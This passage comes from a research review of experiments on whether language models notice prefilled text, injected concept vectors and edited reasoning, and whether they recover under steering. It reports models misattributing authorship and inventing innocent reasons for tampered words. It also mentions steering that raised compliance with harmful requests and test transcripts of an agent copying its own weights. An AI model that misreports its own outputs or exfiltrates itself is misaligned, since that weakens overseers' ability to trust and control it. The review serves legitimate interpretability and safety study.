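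They measure this in two ways. *Prefill detection* means the model reports the prefill when asked. After the model answers, they ask whether someone else wrote any of its earlier text, and it has to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. *Prefill resistance* means the model drifts back toward the answer it would normally give, whether or not it comments on the prefill. In one trial, the prefill began Claude Opus 4.5's answer with praise for a weekend in the city. Opus kept praising the city for a while, ended by recommending the countryside, and then claimed it had written all the text itself, which counts as resistance without detection.

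### Questions with nothing to refuse

If a prefill states that the model wants to take over the world and the model stops partway through its reply, it may have recognised that it didn't write those words, or it may just be declining to continue harmful text. Similarly, a model learns in training which political opinions its character avoids, so it can reject a prefilled opinion as out of character without using any information about the conversation.

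Wang and colleagues therefore used questions like "Tea or coffee?". They had GPT-5 write 3,000, avoiding politics, ethics, AI safety and anything with a factual answer, and kept about half after removing duplicates. They then put each question to each model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. For Opus 4.5, that left 652 questions.

The prefill then argued for the option the model normally rejects. In a second set of trials, it argued for the option the model normally picks, so only the words were foreign. In the main test, the model had written the prefills itself in a separate session, where it was told which side to take.

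These precautions only partly work, because Opus can still disown an opening sentence as something it would not say. In 57% of its explanations for disowning one, Opus said that the text claimed experiences or preferences it doesn't have. In one case, it objected that it can't taste gummies.

### What the models said and did

Eight models accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. The table shows how Opus 4.5 responded to prefills that argued against its usual choice.

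| Location of the prefill | Says "not me" | Resists but says "me" | Says "not me" but doesn't resist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inside the reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Opening words of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 28% | 4% |

Opus never denied writing its own unaltered text, so its denials are reliable even though it misses most prefills. In at least about a third of trials, it either detected a prefill without resisting it or resisted one without detecting it. Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

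Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of prefilled reasoning and 66% of prefilled opening words, far more than Opus, with a false positive rate of at most 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models almost never identified a prefill as not their own. They may be unable to detect prefills, or ordinary prefills may not be unusual enough for them to detect. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the prefills in a babyish internet dialect, Gemma labeled 95.7% of them as not its own, while DeepSeek still labeled 92.5% as its own.

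Detection also depends heavily on how Opus is questioned. When Opus could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on prefilled reasoning rose to 96%. When the question didn't mention prefill attacks, its accuracy fell in every condition. Warning Opus in advance raised both detection and resistance, but it also made Opus reverse 12% of its own genuine earlier replies, up from 1%.

### Style and preference

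To find out what the models relied on to detect prefills, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the prefills without changing the argument. They report the effects as odds ratios. If a model detects 10% of prefills, the odds are 1 to 9, and an odds ratio of 4.7 means detection rises to about 34%.

For the three Claude models, a foreign style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 to 22.7, while arguing for the wrong option multiplied them by less than 2. Arguing for the wrong option had a larger effect on resistance, multiplying its odds by 6.5 to 32.4 across the eight models, while style had little consistent effect. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception on detection, which depended on the direction of the argument and not on style.

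Opus's explanations partly fit this. For opening words and complete replies, most of them were that the text didn't sound like Opus's writing. For prefilled reasoning, 97% were about unusual structure, mainly a visible tag marking the text as thinking. These explanations may not reflect the real cause. A published example of Opus's unaltered output contains the same tag, so the tag alone probably doesn't account for its answers.

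Resistance seems to depend on how firmly the model holds the preference. The more consistently Opus had chosen an option beforehand, the more often it returned to that option, while detection stayed flat. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, its resistance to prefilled reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When it objected in those trials, it blamed the wording of the question or said it had been overthinking, and it almost never said that someone else had written the text. A strong preference is enough to explain this behaviour, even if the model doesn't notice an intervention.

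### Longer transcripts

The evidence is less clear outside these short exchanges. Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to do something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights out of the company. Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns in 88% of cases. But none of the transcripts showed real misbehavior by Opus, so nobody knows how often it would disown that too.

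When models judged whether they had written an ordinary transcript, they often relied on features that have little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful software fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.5 cited hidden tags that the testing software had attached to another model's messages, and those tags changed its answers on chat logs by 24 percentage points.

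In a further test, researchers gave 14 models the same conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at rating which turns were replaced, with an AUROC of 0.80. However, the original turns came from public datasets, not from the model being tested. Success therefore shows that a model can spot a turn that doesn't match the others, which a careful human reader could also do. When the researchers asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of continuations mentioned tampering.

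### A prefill in the model's own style

A language model computes its activations from the text, and nothing in that computation records who chose each word. If an experimenter inserts exactly the words the model would have picked, the model ends up in the same state, apart from rounding differences, as if it had picked them, so it has no way to detect the insertion.

The only evidence comes from how likely the words were. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model would have written the text $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the other person would have. Bayes' rule gives

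$$\frac{P(\text{inserted} \mid x)}{P(\text{own} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{inserted})}{P(\text{own})} \cdot \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose an experimenter draws a word at random from a list of 50, so $q = 0.02$. If the model would have said that word with probability 0.0001, the word multiplies the odds of insertion by 200. If that probability were 0.02, the word would be no evidence either way.

Wang and colleagues came close to the second case by having the writer of each prefill imitate five of the target model's normal answers. Opus's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Sonnet's fell from 89% to 4% for prefilled reasoning. Resistance fell less, as expected, because these prefills still argued for the option that the model normally rejects. In principle, the models could have inferred from that option that the text had been inserted, but they hardly did so when asked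 who had written it.

### The "bread" experiment

A model could estimate $p(x)$ by rereading the conversation and working out from scratch what it would have said, or by looking back at what it had been about to say. Lindsey tested whether Claude models do the latter.

He asked Claude Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind on reading a line such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and prefilled its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically apologised and called it an accident. He repeated the trial but added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the line, before the prefilled word. The model then apologised less often. In some trials it said that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

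The text is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the activations at the line, which remain in the key-value cache. Lindsey also ruled out two simpler explanations. An unrelated concept vector lowered apologies less than the matching one, so general disruption isn't enough to explain the effect. Adding the "bread" vector to the later question had no similar effect, so having "bread" active when the model answers isn't enough either.

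Lindsey suggests how such a check might work. As the model reads the line, it predicts the word it is about to say. When he asks whether it meant the word, an attention head could produce a query that represents the word in the transcript and compare it with keys that represent the predicted word. If they matched well, the model would answer "I meant it". The injection makes "bread" part of the prediction, so the prefilled word matches. Lindsey has not traced such a head in this experiment.

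The vector could also have worked by changing what the line seems to be about. If the line about the painting now looks partly like a line about bread, the model could work out that "bread" is a sensible answer without consulting any earlier prediction. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the line correctly, but copying may rely on early layers that the injection doesn't touch. So the experiment shows that the model uses earlier internal states, but not that those states amount to a stored intention. A more precise test would leave the line alone and change only the activation just before the answer, where the model predicts the next word.

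### Why the best layer differs

The injection reduced Opus 4.1's apologies most when applied at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. It had no effect at the layer about two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at detecting injected thoughts.

Part of the reason could be where in the text Lindsey added the vector. In the injected-thought experiment, the vector acts while the model writes its answer. Here it acts only on the earlier line, and the layers above the injection have to carry its effect forward to the answer. But this can't be the whole explanation. Lindsey used the same kind of prompt and the same positions when he injected a word over a sentence and asked the model to name the word, and the two-thirds layer was again the best.

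He concludes that the model uses different mechanisms to report a thought and to check whether an output matches what came before. That is plausible, but the layer where an injection has the most effect may not be the layer where the model makes the comparison. The result also comes from only one model and 50 sentence-word pairs.

Whatever the mechanism, the model can mistakenly report that it intended a word Lindsey chose, because the check depends on whether the word was expected, not on who put it there.

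### Edited reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and an experimenter can edit it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) on difficult exam questions. They altered half of the chains and told the models that their chains might have been altered. Without that warning, the models did no better than chance at detecting the changes.

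With it, accuracy was usually only a little above 50%, and the difference was often not statistically significant. This was true on most of the science and general-knowledge questions even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, and broadly true when they replaced the whole chain with another model's. Asking the models to flag changes while they were still reasoning mostly worked no better.

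How well the models found an edit depended on the evidence it left in the text. Napa and colleagues told them that one step had changed and asked which. On general-knowledge questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time. An irrelevant step is visible to anyone who reads the text. After a deletion, every remaining word is the model's own, and the only clue is a jump between two steps. A good paraphrase changes the wording but leaves the argument intact.

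The researchers also inserted the same kinds of edit into reasoning chains from other models. The models detected these about as well as edits to their own reasoning, and Napa and colleagues conclude that self-awareness plays no role. The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it tests whether a model notices damage more easily in its own text, and a model could recognise its own text without having that advantage. The general-knowledge set also had only 200 questions, so the comparison could easily have missed an advantage of several points. The replacement trials test recognition more directly, and their weak results are better evidence against self-recognition in these four models.

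These results are much weaker than Sonnet 4.5's 89% on prefilled reasoning. The models and tasks were different, and Sonnet was reading a casual argument for an option it normally rejects. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading proprietary models because the developers don't let outsiders prefill the reasoning.

### Swapping words as the model writes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered the answers of 19 open-weight models as they wrote them. Whenever a model wrote "the", he replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and let the model continue. He never told the models that this might happen.

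The answers usually became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of answers noted that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% overall said that one had been substituted. Models more often made up a harmless cause. After "Rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" In another answer, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra" and corrected it to "Canberra" without explanation.

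The true explanation is hard for a model to give because the software replaces "the" even when the model is trying to name it as the missing word. A model could still say that its text had been altered, but it would have to think of this possibility unprompted.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is higher the less likely the model considered each word:

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an untouched answer. A rise of 0.54 means that the typical probability of a token falls to about 58% of its normal value ($e^{-0.54} \approx 0.58$). Cetoli takes the higher surprisal to mean that every model registers the intervention internally, but an odd word makes the following text harder to predict whoever wrote it. The rise therefore shows that the swap disturbed the model's predictions, but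 not that the model represented it as tampering. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its answers.

### An open instruction

A user who writes "mention bread in your answer" also steers the model, but without a hidden intervention. The instruction appears in the user's turn, correctly attributed to the user, and the model chooses the words that follow. If asked whether it meant to say "bread", the model should say yes and point to the instruction. Reporting tampering would be a false positive. Avoiding the subject of bread would be ignoring a request, which is different from resisting a prefill. The gaslight prompts that Singh and colleagues used also steer the model without a hidden intervention.

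The instruction and Lindsey's injection may have similar effects inside the model, because both make "bread" an expected word. A check that only tests whether the word was expected would pass in both cases.

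## Returning to the task while the steering continues

Unlike a prefill, which ends when the model starts writing, a steering vector can keep acting on every token. A model that returns to its task must therefore do so while the vector that took it off course is still acting. McKenzie and colleagues (ICML 2026) call this endogenous steering resistance and measured how often it happens.

### The experiment

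McKenzie and colleagues used 38 everyday requests, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, darn a sock or calculate compound interest. For each answer, they picked an unrelated SAE latent at random and added its direction at every token the model generated. To keep the latent unrelated, they excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answers to that request. Where the latents had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because it is hard to judge whether an answer has drifted toward a concept like "polite refusal".

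They tuned the strength separately for each latent, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on first attempts. Few individual answers scored near 30. The average means roughly that the steering pushed most answers completely off topic and left a minority largely on topic.

Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judged the responses. It split a response wherever the steered model explicitly started again, with words such as "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt on how well it answered the request and avoided the steered topic. A response counted as resistance if it contained more than one attempt and the later one scored higher. Four other models regraded a sample, and the judges agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether a response contained a restart.

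The answer about probability and body positions illustrates the judge's criteria. Llama-3.3-70B first told the user to stand with feet together, lean forward with eyes closed and count each "zap" in the body. It wrote that the number of zaps would be proportional to the probability of the event. It went on to a sitting position, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", stated that these methods weren't real, and explained that probability is a branch of mathematics. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, and McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the continuing steering.

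### How often it happens

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the models' answers scored about 91 on average and the models never restarted in 7,892 responses, so the steering caused the restarts.

The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. McKenzie and colleagues repeated the experiment with vectors built from Llama's activations on the titles of random Wikipedia articles. Llama restarted and improved in 3.6% of 278 responses. That is only ten responses, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 6.5%, but 3.6% is close to the original result.

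The comparison between models is less secure because the researchers steered them at different depths: 41% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, 48% through the largest Gemma and about 60% through the other three. Steering at an earlier layer leaves the model more layers in which to counteract it. The researchers also chose the layer for the largest Gemma because it produced more restarts than the alternative, and moved Llama's steering from layer 50, where the autoencoder had been trained, to layer 33, where the results were clearer. Hodgeson (2026), in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, calls the link with model size preliminary, which seems right. Llama-3.3-70B differs from the others in its training as well as its size.

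Restarts also seem to need steering within a particular range of strengths. When the researchers applied the same strength to every latent and tested ten levels, restarts peaked at 2.7% of responses, at a strength slightly below the one that gives an average score of 30. Weaker steering leaves little to correct, and stronger steering produces repetition from which the model doesn't recover. The exact strength at which restarts peak is uncertain, because each level had about 226 responses and the peak represents only about six restarts. The overall rate was lower than in the main experiment because a single strength is too high for some latents and too low for others.

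No independent team seems to have published a replication yet. *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*, an announcement from the company where most of the researchers work, says a grant from the UK AI Security Institute is paying for a continuation of the research. Hodgeson says the plans include tests on more models.

### More attempts, but no better ones

McKenzie and colleagues could make restarts much more common by adding one sentence to the request, which told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed that it was drifting. Llama-3.3-70B then restarted in 31.7% of responses instead of 7.4%, and it improved in 14.8% instead of 3.8%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of restarts that worked:

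$$\frac{3.8}{7.4} \approx 0.51, \qquad \frac{14.8}{31.7} \approx 0.47$$

The instruction made the model try again four times as often, but about half of the restarts worked with or without it. First attempts also scored about the same either way, so the instruction didn't help the model stay on topic from the start.

The researchers also told the model that an SAE latent with a given label was steering its output and to ignore the latent. This raised Llama's rate too, but less than the instruction to watch for going off topic. Accurate information about the intervention therefore helped less than a rule for handling a bad answer, as one would expect if the model works from its text.

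The success rate of one half may partly reflect the benefit of having a second try. Suppose good answers score 90 and ruined ones 0. Llama's first attempts averaged 26.3, so about 29% of them would be good. If a restart were just another try with the same odds, 29% of restarts after a ruined answer would produce a good one. The observed rate is higher, but it counts any rise in the score, including one from 0 to 5.

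### Is the off-topic text enough?

When Llama writes "Wait, I made a mistake!", it may be responding to the steering or to the nonsense about zaps it has just written. To separate the two, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled new answers with the openings of steered, off-topic ones and let the model continue without steering.

| Off-topic text supplied | Trials | Restarted |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 characters | 200 | 7.0% |
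| 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% |
| 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% |
| 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% |

In a comparison run on the same requests, with steering but no prefill, the model restarted only 2% to 3% of the time. An unsteered Llama never restarts when it writes its own answers, so the prefill must trigger the restarts here. The model doesn't need to detect the steering in its activations to restart.

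The comparison with the steered rate of 2% to 3% is imprecise, because the researchers could only take long openings from answers that had stayed off topic for a long time. This excluded requests on which the model had corrected itself early, which lowers the steered rate. With the shortest prefill, the restart rate is no higher than the 7.4% in the main experiment. The researchers also didn't keep the counts for the steered runs at each length. Reading off-topic text is clearly enough to cause a restart, but it isn't clear that steering makes restarts rarer.

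The control also does not prove that the steering's internal traces play no part when the off-topic text and the steering are both present. An experimenter could test this by supplying the same off-topic text with and without the vector and comparing how likely the next words are to begin a restart. The closest existing result is from *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, in which the vector slightly improved detection beyond what was possible from the text alone. But there the experimenter asked the model what had changed, whereas Llama restarts without being asked anything.

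The two conditions differ much more in how often restarting helps. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered ones. The 95% comes from only about 73 restarts, but the gap is too large for that to matter. An unsteered model that restarts is back under normal conditions, where it nearly always answers well, while a steered model restarts with the vector still pushing it toward body positions.

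### Staying on topic afterwards

Reading its own nonsense can explain why the model stops, but not why its next attempt often stays on topic while the steering continues. Once the model has written a few sentences about probability, they make more sentences about probability likely. This happens whenever a model continues a text, and it might be enough to counteract the steering vector.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes of steering resistance from Llama-3.3-70B. They scored steered text in three conditions, using a simpler judge that rated relevance only:

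| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matching length from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic attempt and correction | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points, so ordinary context partly protects the model from steering. The text after the model's own correction scored about 46 points above the baseline. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic context explains roughly half of the recovery and that the cause of the other half is unresolved.

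They offer three explanations for the rest:

1. The wording of a correction may be better context than a general on-topic passage. After writing that methods based on body positions are not real, the model has a statement in front of it that rules out the very topic the vector promotes.
2. Correcting itself may set off processing inside the model that keeps the rest of the answer on topic.
3. The model may use the disturbance itself as information about which direction to suppress.

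A fourth possibility is that the comparison favours the corrected answers. McKenzie and colleagues define steering resistance as recovery, so the correction seems to have already worked in the 447 episodes. The on-topic passages had no such advantage, because the researchers scored whatever the steered model wrote after them.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the main experiment, about half of all restarts failed. If failed restarts score about as badly as steered text with nothing before it, the average over all restarts is

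$$\frac{54.5 + 8.7}{2} = 31.6$$

which is almost the same as the 30.4 for an on-topic passage. On these assumptions there would be no remainder to explain. The assumptions may be wrong, since failed restarts could score well above 8.7 and the episodes may include some that failed. But the experiment as it stands can't show that the model does anything beyond continuing on-topic text.

A fairer version would cut each answer off right after "Wait, I made a mistake!", including the answers in which the correction failed, and generate many new steered continuations from that point. If these still scored much higher than continuations that follow an on-topic passage, it would be worth trying to tell the three explanations apart.

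The first two are hard to tell apart even then. The model's computation doesn't depend on who wrote a word, so any processing that a correction sets off would also occur if someone pasted the correction in. The third makes a clearer prediction. An experimenter could run the model on the whole corrected text without steering, then turn the vector on only for the continuation. The key-value cache would then hold no trace of the earlier steering. If the model relied on that trace to learn which direction to suppress, its continuation should get worse. Another test would replace the body-positions vector with one for culinary terms right after the correction. If the model had learned to suppress one particular direction, it should do worse against a new one.

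### Removing 26 latents

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the parts of Llama-3.3-70B that produce restarts. They took the model's normal answers to the 38 requests, shuffled them so that each request had the wrong answer, and found 26 SAE latents that responded differently to matched and mismatched pairs. They then removed the contribution of all 26 while steering the model as before. As a control, they removed random sets of 26 latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the original 26.

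| Latents removed | Responses | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 selected latents | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random latents (three sets) | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Removing the selected latents cut restarts by a quarter. With this many responses the drop is unlikely to be chance, and removing random sets of active latents didn't have the same effect. First attempts scored about the same in all three conditions, so the latents affect restarting more than they affect answering.

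The latents' function is less clear. McKenzie and colleagues at first called them "off-topic detectors" and took the result as evidence for circuits dedicated to checking consistency, which they compared with the way people control their attention. But only 14 of the 26 latents were clearly more active on mismatched answers, and one was much more active on matched ones. In the later version of the paper, they call the latents "self-correction-associated" and do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

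One latent has a label about hesitation and uncertainty markers, another about expressing uncertainty, and a third about correcting or clarifying. If those labels are accurate, removing the latents might make the model less likely to write "Wait" without affecting whether it detects the problem. The share of restarts that succeeded hardly changed, which is consistent with this explanation, but the latents could also detect the problem and control only when the model restarts.

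The timing of the latents' activity is also inconclusive. In 146 successful corrections, the latents were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that had gone well from the start. Their activity fell once the correction began but stayed at 2.1 times the normal level. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model may still be representing the steering's influence. The latents could also be responding to the off-topic passage, which stays in the context after the model returns to the task.

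The researchers used the same 38 requests to choose the latents and to test them, so they repeated the test on 20 new requests from subjects such as history and biology. The paper reports that removing latents reduced the rate of successful corrections by 30% to 45% on the new requests. That range is correct for removing either of two subsets, but removing all 26 latents lowered the rate by only about 24%, from 5.0% to 3.8%. Each condition had about 240 responses, so there were 12 successes with nothing removed and between 7 and 9 in the other conditions. The new requests show that Llama's restarts aren't limited to the original 38, but with so few successes, they provide almost no evidence about the latents' effect.

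Hodgeson points out that 73% of the effect remains when all 26 latents are removed. Other parts of the model must therefore be able to produce restarts, or to take over when these latents stop contributing.

### Teaching a smaller model to restart

Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever restarts by itself, so McKenzie and colleagues tried to train it to do so. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that drift off topic, include an admission of the mistake and start again. One begins to explain how to add fractions, switches to Roman aqueducts and then returns to fractions. In these examples, they trained the model only on the part from the admission onward, so that it wouldn't learn to drift. They mixed the examples with ordinary answers in nine proportions, then readjusted the steering for each trained model so that first attempts were about equally bad across models.

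The model restarted more often when its training data contained more corrections. McKenzie and colleagues report on their project page that the rate of successful corrections rose from 0.4% to as much as 18.3%, far above the rate for the untrained 70B model. The share of restarts that succeeded stayed flat whatever the proportion of corrections in the data, so the whole increase came from more attempts, as it had with the instruction to get back on track. They also write on the page that the model learned how to succeed at recovery, which the paper's results contradict.

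One reason may be that the model learned to imitate corrections without learning what makes them work. Continued steering may also limit the quality of any second attempt, whatever prompted it. The training examples contained off-topic text but no steering, so the model never had to produce a good answer while being steered. McKenzie and colleagues suggest training under active steering as the next experiment. A higher success rate would suggest that a model can learn to resist steering as well as to start again.

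The 18.3% is also a reason to be cautious about the measure. A model can show a high rate of steering resistance just by habitually starting over, because some second attempts will be better than the first.

### Detectors that are easier to steer

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that models trained to detect injections resisted steering less well than models without that training, which suggests that resistance does not depend on noticing the steering. They tested five of their seven trained models on 150 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. They then steered the models toward the wrong answer at six strengths from 4 to 32. The table shows how often the models gave that wrong answer.

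| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Every model became easier to steer, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Fonseca Rivera and Africa give two explanations. The first is that detection and answering use separate pathways, so the signal that leads a model to report steering doesn't counteract the vector's effect on other answers. The second is that the training damaged the models by changing weights that also store facts and support refusals, which may have made correct answers easier to displace.

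The differences between models fit the second explanation fairly well. Susceptibility to steering rose by far the most in Gemma 2 9B, the model whose maths score collapsed after the training. A model's detection rate predicts the rise less well. DeepSeek 7B detects only half of injections, but its susceptibility rose almost as much as that of Qwen 2.5 32B, which detects 95.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B detects 85.5%, and its susceptibility barely changed.

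Part of the increase may come from the trained models staying coherent rather than from a loss of resistance. At high strengths the untrained models often produce incoherent text, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. At strength 32, 55% of the answers from the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent. Suppose that 40% of all coherent answers are the intended wrong one, before and after training. A model that is always coherent then scores 40%, and one that is coherent 45% of the time scores 18%. The second model looks more than twice as resistant only because it more often fails to give a coherent answer. Comparing the models on coherent answers alone, or counting correct answers as well as the intended wrong ones, would show how much of the gap remains.

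Fonseca Rivera and Africa also computed separate vectors for the trained and untrained versions of each model. They scaled the vectors to the same length, but the directions may differ, and one may simply be better at steering toward the wrong answer.

In a second test, the researchers steered Qwen 2.5 32B toward compliance on 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Without steering, the detection training raised compliance from 1% to 23%. At steering strength 32, the untrained model complied with 19% of requests and the trained one with 55%. Most of that gap existed before steering, but steering still raised compliance more in the trained model (32 points) than in the untrained one (18 points). The study did not include a model trained in the same way on something unrelated to detection, so it is unclear whether this difference has anything to do with detection.

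The result is good evidence that learning to report steering doesn't automatically make a model resist it, and weaker evidence that detection makes resistance worse. The first conclusion isn't very surprising, since the training rewarded correct reports and never rewarded correct answers given under steering.

PopQA also gives a model little chance to recover in the way that Llama-3.3-70B does. A few sentences about zaps are clearly out of place in an answer about probability, and the model has hundreds of words in which to return to the topic. In a short answer, a wrong but plausible name looks just like a right one. Detecting the error requires recalling the correct fact, and the vector acts directly on that recall.

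Models can also act on steering without reporting it. In an experiment from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo-2-32B had a tool that removed any steering the experimenters had imposed. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong steering toward negative valence (a bad state rather than a good one), compared with about 7% under steering in random directions and 4% to 5% under positive steering. In one case it called the tool in the same turn that it denied having personal experiences.

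Using the reset tool differs from steering resistance because the tool ends the steering, so the model never has to work against it. The low reset rate for random vectors suggests that the model isn't just removing any disturbance. But a vector that makes a model treat a conversation as going badly would also make a reset seem sensible, so the model could choose one without representing the steering.

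### Repair without words

Language models also counteract some interventions without any visible error or correction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind as it completed factual sentences, such as ones about which sport an athlete plays. They measured how much each attention layer contributes to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

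One would expect the logit to fall by at least as much as the layer had contributed, because its removal could also upset the layers that depend on it. It usually fell by less. The change in the logit has two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{direct}} + \Delta_{\text{compensation}}$$

The direct effect of removing a layer is the loss of its own contribution, and the compensation is the resulting change in what later layers contribute. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. For example, if a layer had been adding 10 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 3.

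The compensation came from two places. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual, as layer 20 did when the researchers replaced layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer stopped raising it.

Some models learn to cope with missing parts because their developers switch parts off at random during training, a method called dropout. This model was trained without dropout, so its ability to cope must come from something else. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can do without them, but they haven't tested this.

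Part of the repair happens without any layer responding to the change. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final activation by a measure of the activation's overall size. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows that this step, called LayerNorm in many models, compensates for missing parts by itself. Suppose one attention head contributes 2 to a score, the rest of the network contributes 6, and the divisor is 10. The logit is then 0.8. Without the head it would be 0.6, but if removing the head also shrinks the activation so that the divisor falls to 9, the logit is about 0.67. The smaller divisor recovers a third of the loss without any monitoring by the model.

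All of this happens while the model computes a single token, before it has written anything it could read. The restarts in Llama-3.3-70B happen over many tokens and appear in the text. The interventions also differ. McGrath and colleagues removed a contribution, while steering adds one that later layers would have to cancel.

Silent repair can also counter an added vector, at least in diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and refine a whole passage over many steps. In *Subliminal Clocks* (2026), probes could read from these models' activations how far along the process was. When the researchers steered this estimate at layer 6, later layers corrected most of the change, and by the last layers the probes gave nearly the same reading as in an unsteered run. However, steering toward extreme values left a lasting difference.

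If something similar happens in Llama-3.3-70B, the effect of removing the 26 latents in the steering-resistance study might understate their importance, because other parts of the model may compensate. Fonseca Rivera and Africa raise the same possibility for their own finding that switching off the five most important attention heads in a layer hardly affects detection.

Silent repair could also keep some answers on topic without a restart for the judge to count. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure such recoveries with a second judge that looked for any shift from off-topic to on-topic text. A person rated 40 of the same responses without seeing the judge's scores, and gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to those the judge had scored 8 or more. The judge had mistaken answers that never went off topic, and some in another language, for recoveries. The researchers dropped this second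 judge, so the 3.8% covers only recoveries that the model announced, and the number of unannounced ones is unknown.

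## Changing one's own internal state on request

Llama-3.3-70B returned to the subject of probability while McKenzie and colleagues kept adding a vector that pushed against this. In tests of internal control, the experimenter gives the model an instruction and doesn't alter its activations directly. Lindsey notes that every model controls its activations in a trivial sense, because its own weights determine them. The interesting case is when an instruction changes the activations but not the text.

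It is natural to describe this as the model directing its attention, but the word has two meanings here.

### Two meanings of attention

In a transformer, attention is the arithmetic that mixes information across tokens. A head at position $i$ gives each position $j$ a weight and adds up the values $v_j$ according to those weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

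Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ is a key and $d$ is the number of entries in each.

Psychologists use the word "attention" for selective priority. Someone who follows one conversation in a noisy room processes that voice at the expense of the others. The equivalent in a model would be one piece of content influencing later processing more than the content it competes with.

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee priority. Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.88 and "aquarium" a weight of 0.12, but the value vector for "the" has length 0.1 and that for "aquarium" has length 5. Then "the" contributes a vector of length about 0.09 and "aquarium" one of length 0.6. MLPs also add to the residual stream, so content can become stronger at a position without any attention head.

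Experiments on internal control measure how strongly a model represents a concept, not its attention weights. Unless something else is competing with the concept, this is only indirect evidence about whether the model prioritizes that concept over others.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey tells a Claude model to copy a sentence while thinking, or while not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". At every token of the copied sentence, he measures the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the word's concept vector. As a baseline, he also measures the similarity to vectors for other unrelated words.

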